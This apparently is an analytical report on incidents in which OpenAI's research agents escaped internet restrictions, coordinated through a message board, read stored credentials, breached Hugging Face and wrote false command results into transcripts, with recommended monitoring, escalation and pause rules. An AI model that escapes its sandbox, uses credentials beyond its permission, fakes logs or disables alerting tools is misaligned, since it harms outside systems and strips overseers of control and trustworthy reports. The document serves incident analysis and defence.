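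Another weakness was that the volume of data led Wijk and colleagues to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Missing telemetry doesn't explain the decisions in May, June and early July, because people saw the activity and, on 27 June, traced it to its source. Missing telemetry matters more for 8 to 19 July. OpenAI had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, but did not run them on these tests. The transcripts existed, so this was largely a failure to examine them.

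*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Testing them on the same incident therefore probably overstates how well they would detect an unfamiliar one.

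Tampering is also an unlikely explanation. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

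The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that raised the alert about them. If those credentials allowed changes to the tool, the agents could have disabled it, which would have been a shared-cause failure.

The July response was partly the result of a failure to combine signals. One team had seen both the message board and the internet access in May, but the leaders handling the break-in on 5 July did not understand how important the board was. If they had, they might have asked why agents kept looking for ways out, as well as how to close the latest one. But the responders on 27 June had already connected the scan to the board and the test, and the run still continued.

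That decision looks more like a misinterpretation. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but a port scan may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skills. If permitted runs often produce scans, a scan has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A message board between agents that were supposed to work separately is much stronger evidence, because the permitted task gives them no reason to create one.

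The consequences of the misjudgement were probably worse because nobody had a clear duty to escalate. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to raise concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. This suggests that the old rules left too much to the people on call. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have".

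Wrong interpretation and weak escalation rules fit the evidence best of these five explanations. The May and June warnings were direct observations of agents breaking their limits, so better statistics would have added little. A rule requiring a pause after any such observation could have stopped the run two weeks before the intrusion. This conclusion is provisional because OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew.

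External reporting requirements might not have filled the gap. The Next Web points out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain powerful models, but only once a model is on the market. The research model that carried out most of this attack was never put on the market.

### OpenAI's changes and what happened next

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

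Under this rule, responders must justify continuing. On 27 June they knew that the alert was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The pause isn't fully automatic yet. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to end tests when nobody answers a page, and it described fully autonomous shutdown as a long-term goal.

The two periods add up to as much as an hour. At 100 Mbit/s, copying 42 gigabytes of weights takes 56 minutes, so the rule has to work alongside limits on outbound traffic.

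The first public evidence of how the changes worked came on 20 September, when another agent got around its internet restrictions. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. This was a large improvement on July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to an investigation. However, one detected breach can't be used to estimate how many others the monitors missed.

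Stopping the run went much less well. The automatic stop failed, which caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all, Business Standard reports. Staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand, five times the 30 minutes that the rule allows for a severe alert. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades after July as insufficient.

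OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, though monitoring appears to have detected it. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

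The Next Web is more sceptical about detection. It reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for new safety monitoring, and that this monitoring still did not reveal a two-month campaign of edits to a public website, apparently by AI agents. It goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had found breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers. An automated alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents.

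An indirect signal, in this case an unusual data transfer, also exposed the activity that the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests on 28 July. OpenAI says the institute considered the activity unsanctioned because it involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require it.

The delay can be much longer than in the Hugging Face case. A portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, was accessed in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Records that an owner deletes after 30 days would be of little use in such a case.

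### Preserving records and attributing the activity

If data may be leaving, the person on duty should close the connection first, because that takes seconds. They must then copy the flow records, current recordings and job records to a separate, protected account before anyone restarts or rebuilds a machine.

OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package server in July before replacing the server, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement and no messages from the preceding ten days. Someone should therefore keep the evidence and also list what exists, so that an investigator knows what to request.

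Attribution means finding out which job, agent or person caused the activity and whether anyone had approved it. Investigators can match times, accounts and destinations across separate records, and ask any outside organisation involved to search its own records. A useful test of approval, based on the UK institute's reasoning, is whether the activity went outside the agreed boundary and whether the task required it. Attribution can take days, so it should not delay pausing the system.

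### Agreeing on limits and naming who can stop the work

An owner could agree on limits like these before starting a job:

| Evidence | Immediate action | Who may lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| One indirect signal while the action log is intact | Close the job's outside connections and check the log | The engineer on duty |
| Two signals with no known shared cause, or one while the log is missing | Pause the job | The engineer on duty and a security colleague |
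| Direct evidence that an agent crossed its boundary | Pause every job that uses the same model, credentials or shared servers | A named manager who is not responsible for the project's deadline |

The observations of late May and 27 June would both fall in the last row. That row covers related jobs because stopping one agent does little if hundreds of others can read its notes.

Each shift needs one named person who can stop the work without asking permission, and a deputy in case that person doesn't answer. An automatic stop is a useful backup, but the September incident shows that it can fail. The owner should test it regularly with a harmless job that triggers a real alarm, and check that the job stops. The person on duty also needs a written instruction to stop the job by hand if the automatic stop fails, so that nobody treats the failure as permission to continue.

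### Restarting, and the cost of needless pauses

OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after repairing the package server, but its leaders did not yet understand what the agents had been doing there. Four conditions would make a restart safer:

- Someone can explain the signal, including what the agent was trying to do.
- The records cover the whole incident, or the owner has assumed the worst about the gaps.
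- Testers have tried to get around the repair and failed.
- The monitors and the automatic stop have passed a new test.

After the September incident, OpenAI set conditions similar to the third. It said it would keep the wider pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though training had already penalised the behaviour.

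Sometimes nobody will find the cause. Pausing a harmless job indefinitely would be excessive, so the owner could restart it without outside connections and then restore its access in stages. An agent that can reach model weights or other companies' systems should stay paused longer.

Needless pauses delay work. OpenAI says its work on safeguards after July significantly delayed frontier research. Frequent interruptions can also lead staff to raise thresholds or ignore alarms. But one six-hour pause a week would take up only 3.6% of the year, compared with the 20% extra computing cost that OpenAI reportedly accepted for monitoring. Closing a connection or pausing a single job would disrupt less work than pausing the whole system.

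Owners can reduce needless pauses by recording the cause of each one. If software updates keep setting off both the traffic and power monitors, staff can schedule the updates and give the second alarm less weight at those times. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in the remaining pauses, because a job that saved its state ten minutes ago loses at most ten minutes of work plus the time it spends waiting.
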